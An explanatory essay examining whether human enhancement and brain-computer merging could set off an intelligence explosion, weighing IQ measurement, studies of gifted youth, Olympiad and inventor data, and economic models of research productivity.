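# Whether human enhancement and merging with machines would drive an intelligence explosion

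## The argument and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining process in which each gain in intelligence brings the next one faster. Most writers on the subject have machines in mind. A program that is good at designing programs designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Another version starts with people. Biologists or engineers find a way to make people smarter, perhaps by changing their genes or connecting their brains to computers. These smarter people invent things faster than anyone before them, some of their inventions make people smarter still, and the cycle speeds up.

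The argument is hard to judge because it combines several claims, and writers use its main terms (intelligence, enhancement, merging and explosion) in different senses.

### What intelligence means, and what IQ measures

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, compared many definitions, more than 70 according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and identified three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with its surroundings, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent copes when goals and surroundings change. They summarized these features as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition suits the debate because it fits a person, a computer, or a person working with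 a computer.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, does not count a mind as more intelligent merely because it runs faster. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, similarly imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. But speed alone helps a good deal with invention, because a researcher who has the same thoughts in half the time gets to the result sooner.

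For human beings the usual yardstick is the IQ score. A test publisher tries the test on a large sample of people, works out the average and the spread for each age, and places every later test-taker on that curve:

IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a person scored above or below the average for their age. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A score of 130 puts someone in the top 2 percent, but it does not mean they are 30 percent cleverer than someone who scores 100. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, the intelligence researcher Richard Haier (2014) rates IQ tests highly as predictors but blames this kind of misreading for many reports that brain training raises intelligence.

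The average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If the publishers had picked an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 500 and 700, and the second would look 40 percent cleverer, though neither of them would have changed. Ratios of length do not depend on the unit, so a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

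An IQ of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 100. It is 6.67 standard deviations above the average, a score that only about one person in 76 billion would reach under a normal curve. That is too rare for anyone to assemble a comparison group, and most tests stop at 160. The idea that 200 means "double" may come from the early tests, which divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as the average twelve-year-old scored 200 because the child's mental age was double the real age.

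Specialists disagree about whether IQ is an interval scale or an ordinal one. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts. An ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, gives only an order, so a mineral at 8 scratches a mineral at 7, but the numbers don't show how much harder it is. Haier calls IQ an interval scale, while *A Misuse of IQ Scores* places it on an ordinal scale "at best". Haier's remark that a move from 100 to 103 differs from a move from 133 to 136 fits the ordinal reading better. Ratios of scores are meaningless on either kind of scale, and it is safest to treat IQ as a ranking.

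This makes enhancement hard to measure. If a treatment raised everybody's ability without changing their order, the ranking would stay the same, and the average IQ would be 100 again once the publishers had updated their norms. A claim that each generation is "10 percent more intelligent" than the last needs a scale with a true zero, and Haier wrote that nobody had yet found one for intelligence. Chalmers saw the same difficulty in the explosion argument generally. For any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, someone can almost certainly construct a rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

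He avoids the problem by dropping the word and picking a particular ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming skill, then asking which other abilities rise with it. For enhanced people, the natural choice is research output, the useful new results a person produces in a year. Results differ in value, so counting them is messy, but research output has a true zero, which makes a 10 percent increase meaningful.

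### Amplification, enhancement and merging

Intelligence amplification, the broadest term, means raising what a person can achieve intellectually, whether by changing the body or by adding machines. Vinge used the phrase mainly for computer networks and interfaces. His example is a person with a PhD working at a good workstation, who he thought in 1993 could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. A search engine is a borderline case because it leaves the brain unchanged and could be seen as just a fast library. Vinge would count it, since he treats every improvement in access to information as in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. By that definition, people have been amplifying their intelligence since the invention of writing, so the fact that they still do is not evidence that an intelligence explosion is coming.

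Human enhancement means changing a healthy person's body or brain to raise ability above its normal level, rather than restoring a lost function. Chalmers lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational means. The clearest examples so far come from animals. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes how the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who learned faster after the same change would be an enhanced human. Reading glasses sit outside the body, but they can give a scholar another twenty years of work. Whether they only restore sight depends on the standard used, because failing near vision is abnormal in a young adult but normal at sixty.

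Merging with machines means joining a brain and a computer so closely that they work on a problem as one system. A clear but imaginary example is a mathematician with an implant that stores intermediate results, which she can recall as easily as her own memories. An implant that restores speech to a paralysed patient is a less clear case. Electrodes read signals from the brain and a computer turns them into words. Neither could produce the sentence alone, so the device works as a merger, though its purpose is medical. Vinge thought a link of only 100 bits per second would be of great use to people disabled by a stroke. Such a device matters to the explosion argument only if a healthy researcher could do more with it than with a keyboard and a screen.

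Chalmers stipulates that any thinking system with non-biological parts is artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with a brain implant counts as greater-than-human AI under his definition. Someone else could call the same person an enhanced human. The two might then agree about every event in an intelligence explosion but disagree about whether "humans" or "machines" had caused it.

### Where the argument comes from

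The argument for an intelligence explosion was first made about machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the mechanism to a 1959 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the steps. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how its own parts fit together, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage, and he guessed that it would come in 1978.

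In the same essay, Good treated people as a fallback route to an intelligence explosion. He allowed that machines might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against it, and said the main hope of an explosion would then lie with "specially bred men and women". He added that the ceiling might hold only until these specially bred geniuses worked on it. However, by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever moved, which is a weaker claim than that progress would keep accelerating.

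Good named the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Vinge and Chalmers both quote the central passage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, such a machine could design better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

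Vinge widened the field in 1993. He named four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as such an intelligence;
- interfaces so intimate that one could reasonably call their users superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

He would be surprised, he wrote, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

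Vinge held that intelligence amplification was already under way, mostly among people who did not recognise it as such. An obvious exception is the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who set out a programme in 1962 for raising human intellect with computer tools. Vinge thought amplification was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. This is only a reason to expect a head start, since a finished brain may be hard to build onto. Vinge concedes that adding a high-bandwidth connection to the brain's existing pathways would be vastly more difficult than tapping into one of them. He had also hoped to claim that this route was safer, but could not. He thought enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than humans, who carry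 millions of years of deadly competition in them.

Later writers differ over how far people could carry the cycle. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a version in which humans merge with machines. Pearce defends a biological version, a "positive feedback loop of cognitive enhancement" in which people rewrite their own genes, get smarter, and rewrite them better. He grants that inherited changes would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years to add up, so his argument relies on adults editing themselves. Chalmers agrees that an enhanced brain might find further enhancements that unenhanced people could not. But he suspects that enhancement built around living tissue would be at best a first stage, because biology limits how fast a brain can work and the brain's architecture may limit what it can think.

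### Four premises and a conclusion

Good's argument for machines gets from intelligence to more intelligence in one step, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. With people the road is longer. A clever biologist does not make cleverer biologists by thinking. She has an idea, other people turn it into a technique, the technique has to work on brains, and then everyone waits while the patients recover or the children grow up. Four premises cover the distance:

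1. Higher intelligence produces more or better new ideas (the ideas premise).
2. More and better ideas make technology advance faster (the progress premise).
3. Some of that advance raises intelligence further (the feedback premise).
4. Each round gains enough, and takes little enough time, for the process to accelerate (the compounding premise).

The conclusion is that raising human intelligence, by enhancement or by merging with machines, would set off an intelligence explosion.

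The argument needs all four premises. Suppose a pill makes every scientist smarter. If the ideas premise is false, the scientists do better on tests but discover only what they would have discovered anyway, perhaps because discovery depends on luck or stubbornness. If the progress premise is false, they have plenty of new ideas but too few telescopes and clinical trials to test them. If the feedback premise is false, technologies such as batteries, aircraft and crops improve quickly, but none of these advances enhances human brains beyond what the pill did.

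The compounding premise can fail even when everything else goes well. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if the rounds continue forever, the total gain is only about 21 percent. Slow rounds can also undermine the premise. If a cycle gains 10 percent in every round, but each round takes thirty years because a new child has to become a scientist, the yearly gain is under a third of a percent. The length of a full round, called the cycle's generation time, matters as much as the size of the gain.

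If one of its premises is false, this argument fails, but that would not prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Machines might still improve other machines in a cycle that does not involve human brains.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

If enhancement works and technology advances, "faster progress" could still describe three different futures. Suppose an index of technology is growing by 2 percent a year. In the first future, enhanced researchers clear a backlog of problems, the index jumps by 10 percent at once, and growth then returns to 2 percent. In the second, growth rises to 3 percent and stays there. In the third, growth stays at 2 percent for the first decade and then doubles every ten years, to 4, 8, 16 and 32 percent.

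| | At the start | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (2% a year) | 100 | 122 | 181 | 269 |
| One-off rise of 10% | 110 | 134 | 199 | 296 |
| Lasting rise to 3% a year | 100 | 134 | 243 | 438 |
| Growth rate doubles every decade | 100 | 122 | 390 | about 27,600 |

Only the bottom row describes an explosion, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Chalmers notes that physical limits would eventually stop it.

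The word "exponential" causes a lot of confusion here. Vinge writes of "an exponential runaway", and Pearce says that exponential growth starts out almost unnoticeably and then explodes. In the strict sense, any growth at a fixed rate is exponential, including the 2 percent in the top row. Every doubling takes the same time, however dramatic the curve looks. A proponent who shows that enhancement would make technology grow exponentially has therefore not shown that this growth would differ in kind from the top row's.

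It is also hard to tell from the first decade which future one is in. After ten years, the one-off rise and the lasting rise have both reached 134, while the explosion and the world in which nobody did anything are both at 122.

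## Whether higher intelligence produces more new ideas

Researchers can test the premise that higher intelligence produces more new ideas fairly directly, by measuring people's ability when they are young and counting what they have discovered or invented a few decades later. Psychologists have done this with precocious children, and economists have done it with teenage mathematicians, schoolchildren and conscripts. In every group, the higher scorers went on to produce more. It is harder to say how much more, and whether their intelligence was the cause.

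### Children in the top 1 percent

Much of the evidence on very able people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. American schools already tested children of about twelve or thirteen, and the researchers invited those who scored within the top few percent to a talent search (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). There the children took the SAT, a college entrance exam written for people of seventeen or eighteen. Most of the study's participants, over 6,000 people in five cohorts, joined this way.

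A child in the top 1 in 200 and a child in the top 1 in 10,000 may both get nearly everything right on an ordinary school test. Only an exam designed for students five years older could distinguish them. On the SAT of the time, the first child needed at least 500 points in mathematics and the second at least 700. Benbow (2009) estimates that the top 1 percent covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, from an IQ of about 137 to over 200. But few people are in the upper part of that range. On a normal curve, half of the top 1 percent score within four points of the cutoff.

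*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent, whom researchers sorted into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores at thirteen. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to hold a doctorate or a patent, to have published research, or to have a very high income. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population. If IQs in the group followed a normal curve, the bottom quarter would average about 136 and the top quarter about 147, a gap of roughly eleven points.

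The differences continue among people with even higher scores. The review also covers 320 people from Stanley's study and 259 from a similar search at Duke University whose mathematics or verbal scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000. For comparison, Lubinski (2006) gives the share of the first two cohorts of Stanley's study, who were in the top 1 percent, that earned doctorates. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports how many people in two cohorts had won tenure after four decades.

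| | General population | Top 1% | Top 1 in 10,000 (Stanley's study) | Top 1 in 10,000 (Duke) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | under 2% | 28% of men, 24% of women | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a research university | no figure | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one patent | 1% | no figure | 15% | 9% |

Lubinski's own figure for doctorates among the top 1 in 10,000, over half of both men and women, is higher than the table's, so the count depends on which people and degrees the researchers included. The Duke group's 4.3 percent for tenure is barely above the 4.1 percent for the top 1 percent, but the top 1 percent group was older and had about ten more years to get it. The two groups at the right of the table had to meet the same cutoffs, yet one has nearly twice as many patent holders as the other, so something besides the level of ability must account for the difference.

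The kind of ideas people produce may depend partly on which of their abilities are strongest. One study tested the mathematical, verbal and spatial reasoning of 563 participants at age 13. By age 48, 160 of them had published research or secured a patent. Those who published in the humanities or social sciences had tended to be stronger in verbal than in spatial reasoning, while those with patents had tended to be stronger in spatial reasoning. The three scores together accounted for 18 percent of the variation in which type of work people produced. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* reports more generally that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and their pattern of abilities predicts the field. A treatment that improved only verbal reasoning might therefore lead to more literary scholarship but hardly any new machines, and so contribute little to an intelligence explosion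 that depends on technology.

### Teenage mathematicians

Output is easier to measure among competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad, because mathematicians keep good records of who proved what. Each year countries send up to six high-school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, the economists Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the doctorates, publications, citations and honours up to 2015 of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. They compared people from the same country and allowed for the year of competition.

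Each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Of all participants, 22 percent earned the PhD. A student who scored one standard deviation (11 points) higher than another was about 11 percentage points more likely to earn it and could expect to publish roughly 30 percent more.

The relation is steeper for rare achievements. Only 1 percent of participants ever spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour by invitation, and 11 more points added about 1.1 percentage points to the chance. For the Fields Medal, the average chance was 0.2 percent, and 11 more points added about 0.3 percentage points. Agarwal and Gaule also found that gold medallists who went on to a PhD were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people who had never competed and had a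 PhD from one of the ten best departments. The exact multiple is uncertain because only about nine of the 4,710 participants won the medal, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

However, the same data show that ability can easily go to waste. A participant from a low-income country was 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than one from a rich country with the same score, and published 34 percent less. By the rates above, these gaps are as large as those between participants whose scores differ by 13 to 16 points, which is more than a standard deviation. Agarwal and Gaule can't say exactly why. Universities in poor countries may be worse, talented people there may need better-paid work, or participants from these countries may have trained harder for the contest, so their scores overstate their ability. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that publications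 by Olympiad participants would rise by 10 percent if those from poorer countries published at the same rate as those from rich countries.

Contests may also be a poor measure of research talent, since Olympiad problems have known solutions and competitors have only a few hours to find them. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* quotes the mathematician Goro Shimura, who thought that young people serious about mathematics would lose nothing by ignoring the competition. But if the score is a noisy measure of talent, the noise makes the link between talent and research look weaker than it is. It would be a bigger problem if contest training by itself helped people get into good departments, because the score would then predict success without measuring the talent behind it.

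### People who become inventors

Mathematics is an unusual case because a mathematician needs little besides time and a blackboard. Patents are closer to the kind of technology the intelligence explosion argument is about, and two large studies have compared them with test scores.

*The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion and co-authors, 2017) combined Finnish data on incomes and patents with conscripts' scores on army intelligence tests. Agarwal and Gaule describe the correlation between visuospatial IQ and becoming an inventor as significant but relatively weak. The correlation held between brothers close in age, which rules out many family-related explanations, since brothers usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood. Men with richer parents were also more likely to invent, but this advantage shrank greatly once the researchers accounted for the parents' education and the son's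 IQ.

Family background plays a larger part in the American results. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell et al., 2019) linked the patents of 1.2 million inventors to tax records, and used school records to find the mathematics scores of some of the children in third grade, at about age eight. High scorers were more likely to hold patents as adults. But children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families below the median income, and differences in early test scores explained less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as those born in Alabama.

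Intelligence can greatly raise the chance of inventing something and still correlate only weakly with invention, because invention is rare. Suppose 1 percent of people of average ability get a patent and 3 percent of bright people do. Being bright then triples the chance, which is what matters to a society that wants more inventions. Yet in a population made up half of each group, the correlation between being bright and having a patent is only about 0.07, because 97 percent of the bright people have no patent either.

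### The threshold hypothesis

Some psychologists have long held that intelligence helps with creative work only up to a point. In the usual version of this view, the benefits level off at an IQ of about 120, according to *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* by the psychologist Stewart-Williams, who thinks this is false. Others have put the threshold higher. Benbow (1993) names MacKinnon, Renzulli and Wallach among those who thought that being in the top 1 percent in mathematics was enough for exceptional scientific work, and that above this level other factors become increasingly important.

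If raising IQ above 120 produced no more new ideas, the argument for an intelligence explosion would be much weaker. About nine in ten people score below 120, so a treatment that brought them up to that level could still produce a large one-off gain. The next treatment would produce no further gain, and the cycle of enhanced people inventing better enhancements would stop.

The best evidence for a threshold, an IQ above which more intelligence stops helping creativity, comes from tests of creative thinking. In *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, Jauk and co-authors (2013) tested 297 people and used the data to estimate whether and where the relation changed slope. Earlier researchers had simply split their samples at an IQ of 120. Intelligence stopped helping at an IQ of about 100 when the standard was coming up with two original ideas, and at about 120 when the standard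 was many original ideas. Above the threshold, personality became a better predictor. But they found no threshold for what people had actually achieved in creative fields.

That last result fits the data on precocious youth. Achievement is also the outcome that matters for the premise that higher intelligence produces more new ideas, because inventing something that works takes more than thinking of an unusual use for a brick. It also takes years of learning, and intelligence helps with that too.

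Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier researchers saw a threshold because of how they designed their studies. A fair study needs an ability test hard enough to separate very able people from one another, a large sample, several outcomes that few people reach, and enough years for people to become experts. If any of these is missing, higher ability tends to look unrelated to achievement above the threshold. For example, if every physicist in a group gets the maximum score on an entrance exam, the scores can't predict which of them will make a discovery, however much their ability differs.

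In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park and colleagues (2008) grouped 1,586 people from the first three cohorts of Stanley's study by their highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate) and compared their mathematics scores from before the age of thirteen. Within each group, the share of people with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the score. This counts against a subtler version of the threshold view, which holds that high scores help people get into good doctoral programmes but make no difference after that.

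The threshold hypothesis is probably wrong about real inventions and discoveries, at least up to the top 1 in 10,000 in intelligence. Each extra IQ point may still bring less than the last, but whether it does depends partly on the choice of scale, since IQ only ranks people. The choice of scale doesn't affect the strict threshold claim, that people above 120 all produce the same amount on average. If that were true on one scale, it would be true on any scale that kept people in the same order. The evidence can therefore refute the strict claim, even though it can't settle exactly how output changes with intelligence.

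### What a correlation leaves open

The studies compare people who differ in other ways besides intelligence, whereas an enhancement would change a person's intelligence and leave the rest of their life more or less as it was.

Motivation may explain part of the link between early test scores and later achievement. Studies repeatedly find that outstanding scientists work extremely hard, and a child who enjoys mathematics may both score well at thirteen and spend the next thirty years thinking about it. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, followed 714 students from leading American graduate programmes in science and engineering for 25 years. Those who became leaders in their fields worked longer hours than the rest and differed from them in interests, values and personality. A drug that improved reasoning without changing people's interests would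 make some people better able to do research that they would still choose not to do. Most Olympiad participants already choose other work over mathematics research, since 78 percent of them never earned a PhD in mathematics.

Schooling also complicates the precocious youth study. According to Nature (2016), Stanley wanted to nurture the children's intellect as well as study it, and to improve the odds that they would change the world. Lubinski and Benbow report that enough special teaching raises the chance of an outstanding career. If the highest scorers got more of this help, or made better use of it, some of their later lead came from the teaching. This only partly counts against the ideas premise, because an enhanced person could presumably also learn faster and skip grades. But someone would have to provide the teaching, and the person would have to be young enough to use it.

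The third problem, and the one that matters most for a whole society, is competition for places. A brilliant student who gets a post at a top department takes it from somebody else, who might have done nearly as well there. Agarwal and Gaule cite Borjas and Doran's finding that talented Russian mathematicians who came to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed displaced some American mathematicians. If everyone became smarter at once, the number of posts, grants and prizes would stay the same. Studies of individuals overstate the gain to science because they count everything the winner produces and leave out what the loser would have produced in the same post. They can also understate it, since good researchers help their colleagues do better work.

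The Finnish comparison of brothers is the strongest evidence on cause, and it suggests that intelligence itself helps people produce new ideas. But the comparison is observational, and a brighter brother may also have been a more determined child. Settling the question would require raising the intelligence of randomly chosen adults and counting their later discoveries, and nobody has a treatment that can raise adult intelligence in this way.

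### Could many ordinary researchers replace one exceptional one?

A smarter person might simply have the same ideas sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three ways in which an intellect could greatly surpass a human one:

- Speed: it does everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective: it consists of many lesser minds, organized so that together they far outperform any existing mind or group on a wide range of problems.
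- Quality: it is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, in something like the way that humans think better than chimpanzees.

Science already relies heavily on collective intelligence, since the research workforce has grown enormously. If more minds or faster ones can do everything that better minds can, then hiring and training more people is a cheaper alternative to enhancement. If they can't, a few exceptional minds might be worth more than any number of ordinary ones.

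Some arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an ordinary mathematician has a probability p of solving a certain problem in the course of a career. The chance that at least one of N such mathematicians solves it, working independently, is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an ordinary mathematician has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular new idea, and an exceptional one has a 50 in 10,000 chance. Fifty ordinary mathematicians working independently then have a 0.499 percent chance that at least one of them finds it, so they are an almost perfect substitute for the exceptional one, who has a 0.5 percent chance. But if the idea is beyond an ordinary mathematician's ability, the chance is zero however many of them try.

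The Olympiad data do not show which kind of problem is more common. In a 2019 draft of their paper, Agarwal and Gaulé wrote that exceptional teenagers have an "irreplaceable ability to create new ideas". The published version claims only that other mathematicians could not easily replace the lost work. Even that is hard to infer from prizes. The Fields Medal committee awards a few medals every four years however strong the field is, so a person's chance of winning depends on the competition. If every Olympiad gold medallist had left mathematics, other people would have won the Fields Medals, and some of them would have proved some of the same theorems a few years later.

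Studies of what happens when leading scientists die give more direct evidence. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. But *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay and others, 2019) found that researchers who had not worked with the dead scientist then moved into the field and published more, and that their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. So a field can replace its stars, and sometimes improve, but the replacements may be people who were nearly as exceptional and had been waiting for a chance. Famous cases of simultaneous discovery have the same limitation as evidence. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus, which shows that the world could have done without Newton, but not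 that it could have done without both men.

A single researcher thinking a thousand times faster has an advantage over a thousand researchers because she can work quickly through a long chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before, without having to explain it to anyone. A problem that takes twenty years of continuous thought would take her about a week. She would also go on learning for what felt to her like centuries. Vinge's fast-thinking dog, which never reaches a human insight, is probably too pessimistic a comparison, because an ordinary mathematician can usually follow an exceptional one's proof once it is written down, even if she has no way to find the right steps among all the wrong ones herself.

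Speed may help less than better judgement on problems that take many steps. If each step in a proof offers ten plausible moves and only one is right, a twenty-step proof has 10^20 possible routes. A thousand times more speed, or a thousand times more people, would take the search only three steps deeper in the same time, because each step multiplies the number of routes by ten. A mathematician who can immediately rule out eight of the ten moves at each step has only 2^20 routes to search, or about a million. Real mathematicians don't search this blindly, and they can often check a partial result before going on, which makes the search much smaller. But the example gives a reason why speed or numbers could be a poor substitute for judgement on problems that take many steps and a good one on problems that take few, such as testing a long list of compounds.

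Test scores can't separate faster thinking from deeper thinking, because the SAT and the Olympiad both have time limits. A student who scores 35 on the Olympiad may see things that a student who scores 16 would never see, or may just see them before time runs out. Either would support the premise that higher intelligence produces more new ideas, since a faster thinker produces more ideas a year and a deeper one may produce ideas that nobody else would have had. The difference becomes important later, in estimating how much each round of the cycle gains.

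### Beyond the human range

All of this evidence comes from people within the normal range of human ability, so it may not apply to enhancements that take people beyond that range.

Suppose a treatment raised everyone's IQ by 15 points on today's scale. The share of people above the present cutoff for the top 1 percent would rise to about 9 percent. The share at the level now reached by 1 person in 10,000 would rise to about 1 in 300, or some thirty times as many people. In the two samples, people at this level held patents at nine to fifteen times the ordinary rate. Nearly all of them would score within the range researchers have studied, so the estimate does not depend on claims about superhuman minds. It does assume that people who reach a score through treatment behave like people who grew up with it.

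The explosion argument depends on repeated rounds of enhancement. After four rounds of 15 points each, the average person would have an IQ of 160. The two samples at that level total 579 people, and there is hardly anyone above it to study.

The trend shows no sign of stopping at the top of the range that researchers have studied, which is one reason to expect it to continue. It would be odd if intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the human level, since that level depends a lot on skull size and the brain's energy needs, and not on the difficulty of physics. The comparison with chimpanzees supports the same conclusion. Their brains are broadly similar in design to human brains but about a third of the size, and they have no science.

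But trends that hold within a range often fail outside it. Height helps basketball players across the range found in the professional game, but a player three metres tall would probably have heart and joint problems. Tsien's mice learned better but also felt more pain, and such side effects might grow with larger changes. The chimpanzee comparison is also weaker than it looks, because evolution took millions of years to make that change and discarded the versions that didn't work. The comparison shows that brains can get much better at producing ideas, but we can infer little from it about how much modification could improve a human brain, and nothing about whether the next step up would be as productive as the last.

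## Whether more research effort makes progress faster

Nobody has enhanced a whole country's researchers, but many countries have hired more of them. Doubling a researcher's productivity is roughly equivalent to adding a second researcher, so the results of this hiring are probably the best guide to what enhancement would do for technology. American research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, yet the country's productivity now grows more slowly than it did then.

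That looks bad for the progress premise, which holds that more and better ideas make technology advance faster. How bad depends largely on two numbers in one equation.

### The research production function

Economists call the equation the research production function. It relates the rate of technological advance to research effort and existing technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP), which rises when the economy gets more output from the same labour and capital.
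- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is research effort, roughly the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ (duplication) determines how far progress rises with effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41 percent more, because they repeat each other's work.
- β (difficulty) determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

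Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ · L^λ / A^β

If β is 0, the same researchers can produce the same percentage growth no matter how advanced technology becomes. If β is 1, the growth rate they can produce halves when technology doubles. If β is 3, it falls to an eighth.

Paul Romer introduced the original model in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). He started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A carmaker that builds a second factory has to pay for new machines and workers, but it can reuse the car's design for free. Romer set λ to 1 and β to 0, so doubling research effort would permanently raise growth from, say, 3 percent a year to 6 percent. On his assumptions, one successful round of enhancement would be enough to speed up progress permanently.

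Charles Jones pointed out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that research effort had risen enormously while growth had stayed about the same. His version has a β above 0, so growth fades towards zero if the number of researchers stays fixed, and steady growth needs a research workforce that keeps expanding. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2018 interview in which Romer accepted that Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns. Romer said one possible reason was a "fishing-out effect", in which each discovery leaves fewer for others to make.

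### How fast ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and two other economists later tried to measure the decline field by field in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided each field's growth rate by its effective number of researchers and called the result research productivity. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of educated workers, since a budget can rise just because salaries do.

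Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The number grew by a steady 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, but the number of researchers needed to sustain that rate rose 18-fold. Similarly, yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

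Bloom and colleagues measured progress in medicine by the years of life gained from falling death rates, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. Research productivity fell here too, by factors of 1.2 to 25 for heart disease and various cancers.

A slowdown in any one field proves little about technology as a whole. Inventors eventually ran out of ways to improve the horse cart, but by then other people were working on cars. So Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole American economy, where progress in new fields can make up for slowdowns in old ones. They found that research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, and that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

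Doubling every 13 years means growing by a little over 5 percent a year, while TFP grew by an average of about 1.7 percent a year over the period. If λ is 1, dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of about 3.1.

The same calculation for chips gives a β of only about 0.2, because transistor counts rise so fast. β depends on the units of A, so this low value doesn't mean that chip research has hardly become more difficult. The doubling time of research effort is easier to compare, at about 10 years for chips and 13 for the economy.

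### What one doubling would achieve

Suppose a treatment permanently doubles every researcher's productivity. Technology had been growing by 2 percent a year, and the number of researchers had been rising just fast enough to sustain that rate. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the equation gives the following path.

| Years after the treatment | Growth rate | Technology compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
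| 0 | 4.0% | the same |
| 10 | 2.7% | 13% higher |
| 20 | 2.3% | 19% higher |
| 30 | 2.2% | 22% higher |
| 50 | 2.0% | 24% higher |
| Long run | 2.0% | 25% higher |

Growth doubles at first, then falls back as the researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner. In the long run, technology ends up higher than on its old path by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is 1.25. At 2 percent growth a year, that is a lead of about eleven years. The research workforce in this example takes the same time to double, so the treatment raises technology as much as bringing forward one doubling of the workforce would.

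This is a one-off gain. To raise growth from 2 to 3 percent permanently, researchers would have to become about 3.1 percent more productive every year, on top of the growth in their numbers. At that rate, each researcher's output would have to double about every 22 years. Whether inventions could supply those further gains depends on how strong the feedback is.

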